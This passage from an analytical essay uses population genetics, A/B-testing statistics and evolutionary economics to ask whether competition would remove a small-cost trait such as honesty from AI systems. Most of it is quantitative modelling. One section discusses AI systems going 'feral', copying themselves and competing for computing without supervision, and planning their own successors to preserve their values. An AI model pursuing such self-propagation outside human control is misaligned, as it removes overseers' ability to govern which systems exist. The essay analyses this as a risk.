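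The outcome depends on how quickly conditions change. *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* (McEnany and Good, 2026) explains that rapid changes cancel out, so whether a mutation spreads depends on its average effect. If conditions change more slowly than a mutation spreads, it succeeds or fails under one set of conditions, and its costs under others don't matter. The cases in between are more complicated, because a single spell can greatly change the mutation's share but is too short for it to take over. For a swing of 5% per generation, a spell must last about 20 generations to change the ratio of mutants to non-mutants by a factor of 2.7. Variation in the length of spells also matters. According to *Genomics of cellular proliferation in periodic environmental fluctuations*, selection on new mutations was weaker in simulations by Cvijovic and colleagues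 when conditions alternated slowly and irregularly.

Danino and Shnerb give a formula for a simple version of the problem. Pairs of individuals compete, the winner reproduces and the loser dies. A newcomer has an average advantage s, and conditions randomly add or subtract a swing γ, with each spell lasting δ generations on average. Chance dominates until the newcomer's descendants reach a threshold number

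(e^(g/s) − 1) / g, where g = γ²δ / 2

and above the threshold they almost certainly take over. If the whole population is smaller than the threshold, the two types compete almost as if they were equally good. The table treats the lean variant as the newcomer, with an average advantage of 0.5% and a swing of 5%.

| Average length of a spell | Threshold number of copies |
|---|---|
| No fluctuation | 200 |
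| 1 generation | 230 |
| 10 generations | 900 |
| 20 generations | 5,900 |
| 40 generations | 440,000 |
| 100 generations | 580 billion |

So fluctuation can make a half-percent disadvantage nearly neutral in much larger populations than drift alone can. Even above the threshold, a trait with that disadvantage can still take over. With a million copies and spells of 40 generations, the formula gives one new copy with the trait about a 1 in 1,600 chance of taking over, compared with 1 in 180 for one new lean copy. Under constant conditions, the chance for the copy with the trait would be practically zero.

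Pande and Shnerb (2020) explain the difference in *Taming the diffusion approximation through a controlling-factor WKB method*. A trait that is harmful on average can still take over through an unlikely run of good periods, and the length of the run it needs grows only with the logarithm of the population. Its chance of taking over therefore falls as a power of population size instead of exponentially. This requires swings larger than the average disadvantage, so that the trait is sometimes an advantage. A trait that always makes a system between 0.1% and 0.9% worse overall has no good periods, so it can't take over this way.

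*Effective fitness under fluctuating selection with genetic drift* reports a simulation in which a mutant gained 1% per generation in some conditions and lost 10% in others. The mutant took over a population with an effective size of 1,000, despite an average disadvantage of about 0.6% per generation. This is a single chosen example, so it shows only that such an outcome is possible.

McEnany and Good also found that in large populations where many mutations compete at once, mutations that alternately helped and harmed could be 10 to 100 times as likely to take over as mutations with a constant effect equal to the same average. The temporary advantage produced more descendants, which then acquired useful mutations of their own. An AI system might benefit similarly if revenue from one popular season paid for lasting improvements, but their evolutionary model doesn't establish that this happens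 in markets.

Applying any of these results to AI requires deciding what counts as a generation. If a generation is a quarterly decision about which systems to fund, a spell of 40 generations lasts ten years. In the usage data, large shifts happen within about a year, or four generations, so fluctuation would raise the threshold only modestly. If a generation is a weekly decision about how to allocate computing, 40 generations take about nine months, which is much closer to the pace of change in ChatGPT use. Weekend swings would mostly cancel out in either case.

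The biological models also start with one new individual in a population of fixed size, while a developer can give a new AI model to millions of users on its first day and retire it within a year. In the biological models, the two types compete for the same limited set of places under the same conditions, but a developer could keep both variants by sending coding requests to the lean one and writing requests to the one with the trait.

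## Must anyone measure a cost for competition to remove it?

A trait's performance cost can be too small to detect and still affect which systems survive. A developer has to release one version or another even when its tests can't show which is better. If it chooses by test score, it will pick the version without the trait somewhat more often than the version with it, because the trait lowers scores on average even when the tests can't distinguish the difference from chance.

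### Choosing on weak evidence

On the 500-question paired test described earlier, a developer who picks the higher score chooses the lean variant 60% of the time when it is truly 0.5 points better, and 51% of the time when it is 0.04 points better. Both figures come from the formula

chance of choosing the lean variant = Φ(true difference / standard error)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre. The measured difference has a standard error of about 2 points, so the two figures are Φ(0.25) and Φ(0.02).

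With a true difference of 0.5 points, the same test would give a significant result in either direction less than 6% of the time, compared with 5% for two identical variants. The test is almost useless for showing that the trait lowers performance, but picking the variant with the higher score would still favour the lean one 60 to 40.

Noise reduces the lean variant's advantage much less than it hinders detection. If each answer were ten times as noisy, detecting the loss would take a hundred times as many questions, but the lean variant's advantage over an even chance would fall only about tenfold, from 10 percentage points to 1.

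More precise measurement may also do little to make developers choose the candidate without the trait more often, because two candidate models usually differ in many other ways. Suppose these differences typically make one candidate 5 points better or worse than the other. A developer who could measure quality perfectly would choose the candidate without the trait 54.0% of the time. With a standard error of 2 points, the developer would choose it 53.7% of the time. In this case the trait survives mainly because other differences outweigh its effect on quality.

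The tilt disappears only if the cost does not affect the developer's choice. This happens when every candidate has the trait, or when the developer chooses for reasons unrelated to performance.

### Stricter rules for switching

Many companies keep the current version unless a new one is significantly better. With the same numbers, a developer following this rule would replace a version that has the trait with the lean variant in 4.4% of tests, and would do the reverse in 1.4%. A switch to the lean variant is therefore about three times as likely as a switch away from it, compared with only 1.5 times for a developer who always picks the higher score. Requiring significance favors the lean variant more because significant results lie far out on the bell curve, where a small shift of the curve makes the largest proportional difference.

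If a developer repeats such tests with fresh questions, the share of time it spends with the lean variant approaches

chance of switching to lean / (chance of switching to lean + chance of switching away)

Under the strict rule this is 76%, compared with 60% for the developer who picks the higher score, but it takes longer to get there. A developer who starts with the trait and follows the strict rule needs about 27 rounds before its chance of having the lean variant passes 60%.

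A company that wants the best average result has little reason to be so strict. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, analysed A/B tests at Netflix, where the true effects of past changes clustered around zero. If changes help as often as they harm, and cost nothing to make, the best rule is to adopt whatever measures better, by however little. A noisy gain is weak evidence, but it makes a real gain more likely than a real loss. If past changes did harm on average, the measured gain has to exceed

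−(average effect) × (standard error)² / (spread of true effects)²

For example, suppose changes lower scores by 0.5 points on average, and their true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the measured difference between versions has a standard error of 2 points, the developer should switch only if the new version scores at least 2 points higher.

| Rule | Switch from trait to lean | Switch from lean to trait | Share of time with lean, in the long run |
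|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the higher score | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Switch for a measured gain of 2 points | 23% | 11% | 68% |
| Switch only on a significant gain | 4.4% | 1.4% | 76% |

With a true difference of 0.04 points, the last column would read 50.8%, 51.5% and 52.3%.

For the Netflix programme that Sudijono and colleagues studied most closely, the best p-value cut-off was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. In their simulations, using 0.05 could forfeit nearly 80% of the possible gains. These results assume that putting a change into effect costs nothing. A cut-off of 0.05 would be right if it cost about nine times the size of the average effect, which they roughly equate to a year's work for several engineers or data scientists. It would also be right for a company that weighed losses about 60 times as heavily as equal gains.

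Under the loose rule, an honesty instruction that a developer can delete in minutes is therefore more likely to be removed than a trait that takes another training run to remove. There may also be a practical reason for a strict threshold. Goldberg and Johndrow (2017), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, suggest that 0.05 is too conservative in some settings but may be a rough safeguard against teams that keep testing versions of the same idea until one passes. A team that tested the lean variant five times would have a 20% chance of at least one significant result in the variant's favour, compared with 4.4% for a single test.

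The trait is safest if the developer drops it only when a test shows that it is harmful. Netflix uses some experiments in roughly this way, to identify harmful changes quickly and shut them off, according to *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022). On a 500-question test, a trait that lowers the score by 0.5 points survives 95.6% of the time. But if it faces the same test repeatedly and is never restored once dropped, it has only an even chance of lasting 16 rounds. A trait that lowers the score by 0.04 points has an even chance of lasting 26 rounds, and a harmless one 27, so false alarms would account for nearly all the risk to a trait with a very small effect. Developers can avoid this with methods that limit false alarms across the whole series of tests.

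### Customers who ignore small differences

Customers can also favour the lean variant without comparing anything. Suppose a million people each give a system 20 tasks a day, and one failure in 10,000 annoys someone enough to make them leave. If the system succeeds at 80% of tasks, it fails 4 million times a day and loses 400 customers. At 79.5%, it fails 4.1 million times and loses 410. The ten extra customers leave even though no customer knows the other variant's success rate.

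Economists often describe choices between products with the *logit* model. Each buyer values a product at its quality plus an amount that varies from buyer to buyer, for reasons such as habit, taste or a good first experience, and picks the product with the higher total. If the variable part follows a particular bell-like distribution, then

lean variant's market share = 1 / (1 + e^(−d / s))

where d is the difference in quality and s measures how widely the buyers' other reasons vary. It is the same S-shaped curve that Chatbot Arena uses for its votes. Near an even split, the lean variant gains a share of about d / 4s. If s is 10 points, a half-point advantage gives it 51.25% of the market, and an advantage of 0.04 points gives it 50.1%. The share responds in proportion to the difference, and no difference is too small to count.

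In other models, buyers ignore differences below a certain limit. If nobody switches for less than 5 points, the lean variant's true advantage of 0.5 points does not increase demand for it, even if everyone sees the difference.

But buyers don't all see the same difference. One buyer's tasks happen to suit the lean variant, while another buyer tries both on a bad day. Suppose each buyer's impression is the true difference plus a random error. Suppose also that buyers who think one variant is at least 5 points better choose it, and the rest split evenly.

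| Standard deviation of buyers' impressions | Lean variant's share, no limit | Lean variant's share, 5-point limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69% | 50.0002% |
| 2 points | 60% | 50.5% |
| 5 points | 54% | 52.4% |
| 10 points | 52% | 51.8% |

When buyers' impressions vary little, almost nobody comes near the limit and the cost has practically no effect. When impressions vary as much as the limit itself, many buyers are close to it, and the true difference moves slightly more of them past it in one direction than in the other. A customer who judges a system from a few dozen tasks could easily be wrong by 5 or 10 points, so the lower rows are probably more realistic for individual users. The upper rows may be more realistic for a large company that tests carefully before buying.

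Variation in buyers' limits has a similar effect. If the limits were spread evenly from 0 to 10 points and everyone judged quality perfectly, 5% of buyers would react to a quality difference of 0.5 points and 0.4% to a difference of 0.04.

Prices can also be too coarse to reflect a small cost. A developer that charges whole dollars won't raise a $20 subscription by five cents to cover the overhead. But if its unrounded price is equally likely to fall anywhere between two whole dollars, the extra five cents will raise the rounded price by a dollar about one time in twenty, so the average increase over many prices is still five cents. If there is only one price and its unrounded value is far from the rounding boundary, the overhead won't change it.

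Random variation therefore smooths out the effect of a limit only when it differs between buyers or occasions and is large enough to bring some of them near the limit. If all customers relied on one published score, rounded to the nearest 5 points, a half-point loss would usually leave sales unchanged but would occasionally lose the developer many sales at once. The sales data discussed earlier can't show which kind of market AI developers face.

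### Profit without a diagnosis

An overhead raises a company's costs even if it never appears in a score or on a customer's bill. In the half-percent example, at Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute spending, profit falls by about 0.27% of revenue, even if the accountants don't know why.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, based a general account of competition on this point. He argued that under uncertainty no firm can know which action would maximise profit, because each action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. He proposed starting from which firms survive, instead of the usual assumption that firms try to maximise profit. Profitable firms continue and loss-making firms disappear, whatever their motives and whether or not they know that survival depends on profit.

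He illustrates this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which one can predict where travellers will still be driving later, although no traveller planned a route. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even if no traveller changes course.

Another of his examples is closer to the case of a small overhead. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour relative to their capital now have lower costs and are more likely to survive. The average firm will come to use less labour, but the researcher could not learn why from the businessmen's answers. Similarly, every AI developer could truthfully report that it had never removed a trait to save money, even as developers without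 the trait gained market share.

In Alchian's account, however, a firm doesn't have to be perfectly efficient to survive. It needs positive profits, and to get them it only has to do better than its actual rivals. A developer with a 10% profit margin that loses 0.27 points to the overhead still has a margin of 9.73%. The overhead would only make a firm fail if its margin was already close to zero. If margins were spread evenly from −10% to 30%, about 0.7% of firms would be close enough. As with buyers' limits, this variation smooths the effect, leaving a weak pressure that depends on how many firms are close to zero profit.

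Luck can also keep a firm going for a long time. Alchian borrows an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years, with heirs taking over, perhaps a dozen. A company's long survival is therefore poor evidence that a costly trait it carries is harmless.

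Firms also copy one another, which Alchian treats as the economic counterpart of heredity. They imitate whatever successful firms have in common, often without knowing which features caused the success. Imitation can therefore spread a trait that lowers performance as well as remove it. If the leading developer's model has the trait but leads for other reasons, imitators may copy the trait too. In the earlier example, where candidates differed by about 5 points for other reasons, the better of two candidates had the trait 46% of the time.

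Alchian doubts that a single firm can find the best practice by trial and error. The firm would have to classify each trial as a success or a failure, but in a changing environment it often has nothing comparable to judge the trial against. It would also need a path that improves at every step. He compares the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down to reach the top of the mound. Selection can still work across the economy, because it needs only a variety of firms with different results.

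### When profit becomes expansion

Lower profit removes a trait only if more profitable firms grow faster. Milton Friedman assumed they do in a well-known 1953 passage, which Blume and Easley (2002) quote in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*. He wrote that a business whose behaviour happens to be consistent with maximising returns "will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand", while one that behaves otherwise loses resources and survives only if somebody adds more from outside. *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* (2007), a post on the blog Organizations and Markets that quotes the same passage, objects that economists know little about whether this process is fast and precise enough to leave only efficient firms.

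Blume and Easley worked out when the argument holds. In their first model, firms can't borrow or sell shares, so each grows only from the earnings its owner leaves in it. Returns don't fall as a firm gets bigger. An owner's capital then shrinks towards zero, relative to a rival's, if the product over all periods of

(owner's patience × owner's return) / (rival's patience × rival's return)

approaches zero. Patience here is the weight that an owner gives to next year's consumption compared with this year's. Between two equally patient owners, the one with consistently higher returns takes over, even if the difference is small, because it compounds.

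But patience can outweigh a small cost. Suppose the owner of the system with the trait gets back 0.5% less for each dollar invested, counting the dollar itself, but has a patience of 0.96, while the owner of the lean variant has a patience of 0.95. The ratio is 0.96 × 0.995 / 0.95, or about 1.005. The costlier system takes over because its owner reinvests more.

Outside investors weaken the argument further, because selection then acts on investors and their beliefs, and an investor who is wrong about one firm may do well elsewhere. Blume and Easley give an example in which one investor always puts 87.5% of his money into a good technology and the rest into a bad one that produces 20% less than the best alternative. The other investor correctly forecasts the prices that a fully rational market would reach, and never invests in the bad technology. Yet she never drives him out unless she starts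 with more than about 99.94% of the wealth, because she invests too little in the good technology he favors, and its higher return makes up for his mistake. They chose the numbers to make the point, but the inefficiency that survives is forty times larger than half a percent.

This matters for AI developers because investors pay for much of their growth. Rijo reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI expects to burn $278 billion in cash through 2030. Investors' beliefs about future products probably influence such companies' expansion far more than a saving of 0.27% of revenue would. The saving could still help more directly where demand exceeds supply, because the developer can use the freed computing capacity to serve more customers without waiting for an investor.

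The saving favours the lean variant only if several other conditions hold. The owner has to keep the money in the business. The extra money has to buy extra capacity, which it may not if chips are scarce or the market is full. And the owner has to spend it on more copies of the lean variant, or on successors that also lack the trait. If a developer used the profits from a lean model to build an honest one, the saving would not help lean models spread.

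Even profit may not be the right measure of a firm's fitness. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm with market power can improve its chances of survival by giving up some profit if this harms its rivals more. A trait that cut its owner's profit by 0.5% and its competitors' by 1% would leave the owner ahead of them. But most overheads do not affect rivals this way. A half-percent increase in a developer's processor time, for example, normally harms only that developer.

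### Deliberate selection and differential copying

Choosing models by their scores and letting firms with more profitable models grow both remove variants that perform worse, but they give people very different amounts of control. Boudry and Friederich draw this distinction in *The Selfish Machine?*, in reply to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection would make advanced AI systems selfish. Hendrycks relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet all three, but they point out that pet dogs do too, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient.

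They argue that the deciding factor is who controls reproduction. An animal is domesticated when people decide which individuals breed, and it "goes feral" when it regains control of its own breeding. They considered AI systems domesticated by this standard, since people decided which models to develop, copy and release. A domesticated system can keep a costly trait indefinitely if its breeders want the trait. In the half-percent example, a developer that values honesty more than the saving can put honesty into every model it builds. The company then has no variant without that cost for a noisy test to favour.

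Darwin, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Nature, by contrast, acts on every internal difference that affects survival, and an entangled overhead is such a difference. A developer has to know that the overhead exists to breed it out deliberately. But a system that copies itself from its own earnings would lose ground to competitors that lack the overhead, even if nobody had detected it.

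Darwin also described an intermediate case he called unconscious selection. A farmer who keeps his best animals changes the breed without intending to, including in ways he hasn't noticed. A developer who releases whichever model scores higher changes the trait in the same way. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos seems to have something like this in mind when he predicts, in a passage Boudry and Friederich cite, that systems with "even a slight edge in serving us better" will multiply generation after generation. He doesn't give a size for the edge, but the rule for a noisy choice suggests that he is right about the direction and that the speed depends on how large the edge is compared with everything else that affects the choice.

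Competition between companies complicates the idea of control, because customers may reward a rival that drops the trait. Boudry and Friederich answer that market pressure favours whatever customers, regulators and courts reward. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and accidents can ruin a company. This is a good reason to doubt that competition always removes values that reduce performance. But the argument doesn't cover a trait that customers neither see nor care about, because that trait reduces performance and brings no reward to offset the loss.

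They also point out that AI development fits textbook natural selection poorly. Companies borrow ideas from competitors and replace whole designs at once, so a new model may have no single parent. A developer could take a rival's faster training method without adopting the rival's lack of scruples. Selection would then act on the method without necessarily acting on the trait. But if a developer copied finished models whole, it would copy all their traits, and a trait's performance cost would affect selection every time.

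Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the result could be dangerous if AI systems went feral, copying themselves and competing for computing time without supervision. They add that intelligent systems might still plan their own successors instead of leaving this to blind selection. A system that wanted to keep its values could then accept a half-percent loss of growth to do so, provided it had enough control over its rivals, or enough of a lead, for the loss not to matter.

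### How a small bias builds up

The *selection coefficient*, s, is the proportional disadvantage of a variant in each round of selection. If it stays the same for T rounds,

ratio of trait to lean after T rounds = starting ratio × (1 − s)^T

and the ratio halves about every 0.69 / s rounds. Suppose both variants earn the same revenue from each job, spend everything on computing and reinvest all they earn. A half-percent overhead then makes s about 0.005, and the ratio halves every 139 rounds. If computing is only part of the cost, or owners reinvest only part of the revenue, s will usually be smaller.

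A noisy choice can act much faster. Imagine a large collection of systems in which, each round, developers compare random pairs and replace the loser with a copy of the winner. Let b be the lean variant's advantage over an even chance in a mixed pair. If the trait makes up a share p of the systems, its share after one round is

p × (1 − 2b × (1 − p))

so s is roughly 2b. With a standard error of 2 points, a loss of 0.5 points gives a b of about 0.1, and the ratio of trait to lean halves in under four rounds. A loss of 0.04 points, the most that a half-percent compute overhead took from the benchmark scores worked out earlier, gives a b of 0.008 and a halving every 43 rounds. Here a test that could almost never detect the overhead removes it about three times as fast, per round, as compounding savings would. The reason is that choosing discards the loser completely, while growth only makes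 it slightly smaller. A round of testing and a round of reinvestment may of course take very different amounts of time.

These formulas give the average result. A single developer also has luck to contend with, and how far luck averages out depends on the number of competitors. Suppose one developer splits its computing between the two variants and, after each of T independent tests, moves a fixed proportion towards the winner. The lean variant's expected lead in wins is 2bT, while chance typically adds or removes about √T. The two are equal when

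T = 1 / (4b²)

which is about 26 rounds for the 0.5-point loss and 3,900 for the 0.04-point loss.

| Rounds (T) | Lean variant ahead, 0.5-point loss | Lean variant ahead, 0.04-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% |
| 25 | 84% | 53% |
| 100 | 98% | 56% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 94% |

The inverse-square rule applies here too, because T tests of 500 questions amount to one test of 500T questions, even though the developer never adds up the results.

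This works only if each round brings new evidence. If developers reused the same 500 questions, and all of the 2-point standard error came from the choice of questions, the variant with the trait would keep winning for 40% of developers, however large T became. The trait also has to reduce performance by the same amount each round. If a new training method halves the performance loss from a trait, b halves too, and the bias takes four times as many rounds to outweigh luck.

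## Does a larger number of competitors expose a small cost?

In standard population genetics, a larger number of competitors does expose a small disadvantage. A half-percent disadvantage hardly matters among six competitors but is practically fatal among ten thousand. The strong claim that an unmeasurable disadvantage is nearly neutral regardless of the number of competitors therefore fails in the simplest setting. The claim holds up better when the same chance events affect many competitors, or when one lucky competitor takes most of the market.

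### How chance and cost trade off

In the 1960s, Motoo Kimura proposed that most genetic variation seen in nature is neutral, so chance determines which variants spread. Tomoko Ohta's nearly neutral theory of 1973 added slightly harmful mutations. Whether these spread depends on the selection coefficient s, which measures the harm, multiplied by the *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population where chance would be as strong as it is in the real one. This is usually smaller than the head count, partly because some individuals leave far more offspring than others. According to *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts*, selection dominates when the product is far above 10, chance dominates when it is far below 1, and both matter in between. If s is 0.005, the product reaches 1 at an effective population of 200 competitors and 10 at 2,000.

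Kimura also worked out the chance that a single newcomer's descendants eventually take over. For organisms with one copy of each gene, Okada and Hallatschek (2021), in *Dynamic sampling bias and overdispersion induced by skewed offspring distributions*, give it as

chance of taking over = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

where N is the population size and s is positive for an advantage and negative for a cost. As s approaches zero, the chance becomes 1/N, since every individual is then equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole future population.

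| Competitors | Newcomer with the trait (s = −0.005) | Harmless newcomer | Lean newcomer (s = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.3% | 16.7% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 0.58% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2.2 million | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | about 4 in 10^46 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

With six competitors, the cost makes the trait only 2.5% less likely to take over than a harmless change, but with a thousand, it makes the trait about 2,200 times less likely to do so.

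Over a long period, developers may both add the trait and drop it. With N competitors and a cost of s, a lean newcomer is e^(2s(N − 1)) times as likely to take over the population as a newcomer with the trait. If additions and removals are rare and equally common, a population of six is lean 51% of the time, one of 100 is lean 73% of the time, and one of 1,000 is almost always lean. But if developers add the trait twice as often as they drop it, six competitors all have it about two thirds of the time. Among a thousand competitors, adding it twice as often would make no noticeable difference.

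The exact figures depend on the model. Kimura's formula describes a population that replaces itself all at once each generation. In the Moran process, one individual reproduces and one dies at each step. *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* gives a newcomer's chance of taking over as (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N), where r is its relative rate of reproduction and N is the number of competitors. With r = 0.995 and a thousand competitors, the trait is about 30 times less likely to take over than a harmless change, compared with 2,200 times under Kimura's formula. With ten thousand, its chance is below 1 in 10^24. Random variation has twice the effect in the Moran process, so selection needs about twice as many competitors to have the same effect, but in both models more competitors make a costly trait less likely to take over.

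### What a gene costs

Living things provide a test of the theory because carrying a gene uses energy and populations differ enormously in size. Lynch and Marinov (2015), in *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, found that a gene's share of a cell's energy generally shrinks as cells get larger. *The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022), a book chapter that draws heavily on their work, measures this energy in molecules of ATP, which power a cell's chemistry. Building one cell of the gut bacterium *E. coli* takes about 30 billion ATP. An average gene accounts for about 2,250 protein molecules of 300 amino acids each, and each amino acid takes roughly 40 ATP, including upkeep. That comes to 27 million ATP, or about 0.1% of the cell's total.

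The selection coefficient is about 0.69 times this share. For almost all *E. coli* genes it is between one in a million and one in a thousand, so a half-percent disadvantage would be larger than the disadvantage from carrying nearly any single gene. Experiments that added gene copies or raised gene activity have confirmed disadvantages of this size.

Even DNA that does nothing has to be copied. The chapter's figures allow a comparison for 1,000 extra letters of DNA.

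| Organism | Share of the energy budget | Effective population size | Smallest cost selection can reliably oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-living bacterium | 3 in a million | about 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Yeast and other single cells with a nucleus | 1 in 10 million | 1 million to 100 million | 1 in a million to 1 in 100 million |
| Animals with larger cells | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 to 1 million | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2 million |

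Selection can easily remove the extra DNA from the bacterium, but in animals the burden of carrying it is too small for selection to remove it. Actual genomes fit this theory. Bacteria typically have less than 5% of their DNA between genes, while in animals and plants the coding parts of genes often make up less than 5% of the total. Large organisms differ from bacteria in many other ways, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that population size is the cause.

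Biologists disagree about the energy figures. *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* argues that Lynch and Marinov's cost of making an amino acid is at least 84 times too high for *E. coli*. Much of the disagreement is about opportunity costs, since the higher figure includes energy the cell could have obtained by burning the raw materials instead. The critics' later reply, *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, puts the cost of linking amino acids into proteins at 3.2 billion ATP per cell, or 55% of all the ATP the cell uses, which implies a total of about 5.8 billion. If only the linking is counted, an average gene would take about 0.05% of this smaller total. The gene's share therefore falls by only about half, and is still tens of thousands of times larger than the smallest cost selection can oppose in bacteria.

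The accounting matters more for still smaller differences, such as a change to a single *codon*, the three-letter stretch of DNA that specifies one amino acid. By the chapter's figures, making a glycine takes 12 ATP and making a tryptophan takes 71. Changing one codon from tryptophan to glycine would save a bacterium about 0.002% of its energy budget if it makes 10,000 copies of the protein, and a thousandth of that if it makes ten. Selection could favour the change in an effective population of about 40,000 at the higher copy number, but would need about 40 million at the lower.

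Codon usage partly fits this prediction. In *E. coli* and another bacterium, the average cost per amino acid is nearly 10% lower in heavily used genes than in rarely used ones. The difference is only 1% in yeast, which has smaller effective populations, but it is 3% in a flour beetle, so the differences don't follow population size exactly. If the critics are right about the cost of amino acids, low cost may also explain less of the pattern than the chapter suggests.

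Laboratory tests can miss effects that natural selection acts on. *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression*, by Price, Wetmore and colleagues, reports how *E. coli* grew when individual genes were disabled. The study treated benefits below 5% per generation as unmeasurable. That threshold is ten times the half-percent in the running example and five million times the smallest cost that selection can oppose among 100 million bacteria. Genes with no detectable benefit accounted for 31% of protein production, or about 22% after allowing for genes that can stand in for one another. Some of these genes may help only in conditions the experiment didn't include. Others could have benefits far too small for the assay to detect but large enough for evolution to preserve the genes.

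### The best of many noisy scores

In these populations, selection repeats in every generation. A developer choosing a model, or a buyer choosing a product, may instead compare many candidates once and take the one with the highest score. With two candidates and a 500-question test, this method picks the lean one 60% of the time when the true loss is 0.5 points. How much the odds change with more candidates depends on the rare, extreme errors in their scores.

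Suppose half of N candidates are lean, each lean candidate is better by d, and every score is true quality plus independent noise. A candidate with the trait beats a score of x if its noise exceeds x, but a lean one needs only x − d. The odds that the winner is lean are therefore roughly

odds = P(noise > x − d) / P(noise > x)

where x is the level that winners typically reach, which about one candidate in N exceeds. Adding candidates pushes x further out into the tail of the noise, so the odds depend on how fast the tail thins out there.

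The logit model of buyers' choices assumes that the noise in their judgments follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. Far into its upper tail, each further step of length d multiplies the remaining probability by about e^(−d/b), where b is the noise's scale. If a small cost lowers one candidate's performance by d, the odds that a buyer picks an otherwise identical candidate without the cost instead are e^(d/b), whether there are two candidates or a million.

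The tail of normal noise shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2σ²), where σ is its standard deviation, so the ratio of the two tails is about e^(xd/σ²). The winning level x is about σ√(2 ln N), which gives

odds = exp(d × √(2 ln N) / σ)

These odds rise with N, but only through the square root of a logarithm.

With heavy-tailed noise, the chance of exceeding x falls as a power, x^(−α). The odds favoring a candidate without the cost d over one with it are then (1 − d/x)^(−α), or about 1 + αd/x. The score needed to win, x, grows as N^(1/α) with the number of competitors N, so the odds approach even. With many competitors, the winner is whichever candidate was extremely lucky, and a half-point cost has almost no effect on the result.

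The table gives the chance that the winner is lean when d is 0.5 points and each score has noise of 1.4 points, so two scores have a combined error of 2 points. In the second column, the noise is spread evenly between fixed limits. In the heavy-tailed column, α is 3.

| Candidates | Fixed limits | Normal | Gumbel | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 61% | 64% |
| 10 | 73% | 65% | 61% | 66% |
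| 100 | 99.8% | 71% | 61% | 60% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 76% | 61% | 55% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 80% | 61% | 52% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 85% | 61% | 50.5% |

The square-root formula slightly overstates the figures for normal noise, giving 82% instead of 80% at ten thousand candidates. With normal noise and a loss of 0.04 points, the winner is lean only about 53% of the time, even with a million candidates.

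A result in *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2016) offers another explanation for these columns. The paper studies firms that sell equally good products to buyers with random tastes, and shows that each firm's markup (its price minus its cost) is proportional to the expected gap between a buyer's best and second-best random draws. If the draws are normally distributed, raising the number of firms from 10 to 1,000 only halves the markup. The same gap determines how often a small cost changes the winner, because a loss of d matters only when the top two candidates are within d of each other. For small d and many candidates, the odds of a lean winner are about e^(d/markup), so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 only doubles the exponent.

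Normally distributed noise is probably the most realistic assumption for benchmarks, because each score averages hundreds of answers. Commercial success may have a heavier tail, because a fashionable product can win many times as many customers as an equally good rival. If so, adding candidates would help the lean variant a little on benchmarks and hardly at all in the market.

Repeating a contest exposes a small cost much more effectively than adding candidates to a single contest. A developer would need more than 10^36 candidates for a 99% chance of a lean winner from one contest with normal noise. In Kimura's model, about 460 competitors are enough for the population to be lean 99% of the time, because the half-percent cost applies again in every generation.

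But even repeated selection becomes weak when a few individuals leave most of the offspring, as in some marine species and in infections spread mainly by a few people. Okada and Hallatschek modelled populations where the chance of leaving more than u offspring falls as u^(−α). When α is 2 or more, Kimura's formula applies, and a lean newcomer with an advantage s of half a percent takes over a large population about 1% of the time. When α is 1.5, the chance is roughly s², or 1 in 40,000. When α is 1, it is roughly 1/N^(1−s), where N is the number of competitors. With a million competitors, that is only about 7% higher than the chance for a newcomer with no advantage, whereas under Kimura's formula it would be about 10,000 times as high. These results are for advantageous mutations, so they don't show how often the costly variant spreads.

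### Luck that hits everyone at once

So far, each candidate's luck has been independent of the others', so it averages out across a large group, but noise that affects every system with the trait does not. If all these systems rely on the same training method, a flaw in that method hurts all of them, and if journalists favor honest models, all honest models benefit.

Suppose selectors compare the average of all lean systems with the average of all systems that have the trait. With half of N systems in each group, the standard error of the difference is

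√(shared noise² + 4σ² / N)

where σ is again 1.4 points. Without shared noise, the error falls from 2 points with two systems to 0.28 with a hundred, and the lean group comes out ahead 96% of the time. With 1 point of shared noise, it comes out ahead 59% of the time with two systems, 68% with a hundred, and 69% with any larger number. If the shared noise changes from round to round, as it does when the task mix shifts, time can still average it out, but more systems can't.

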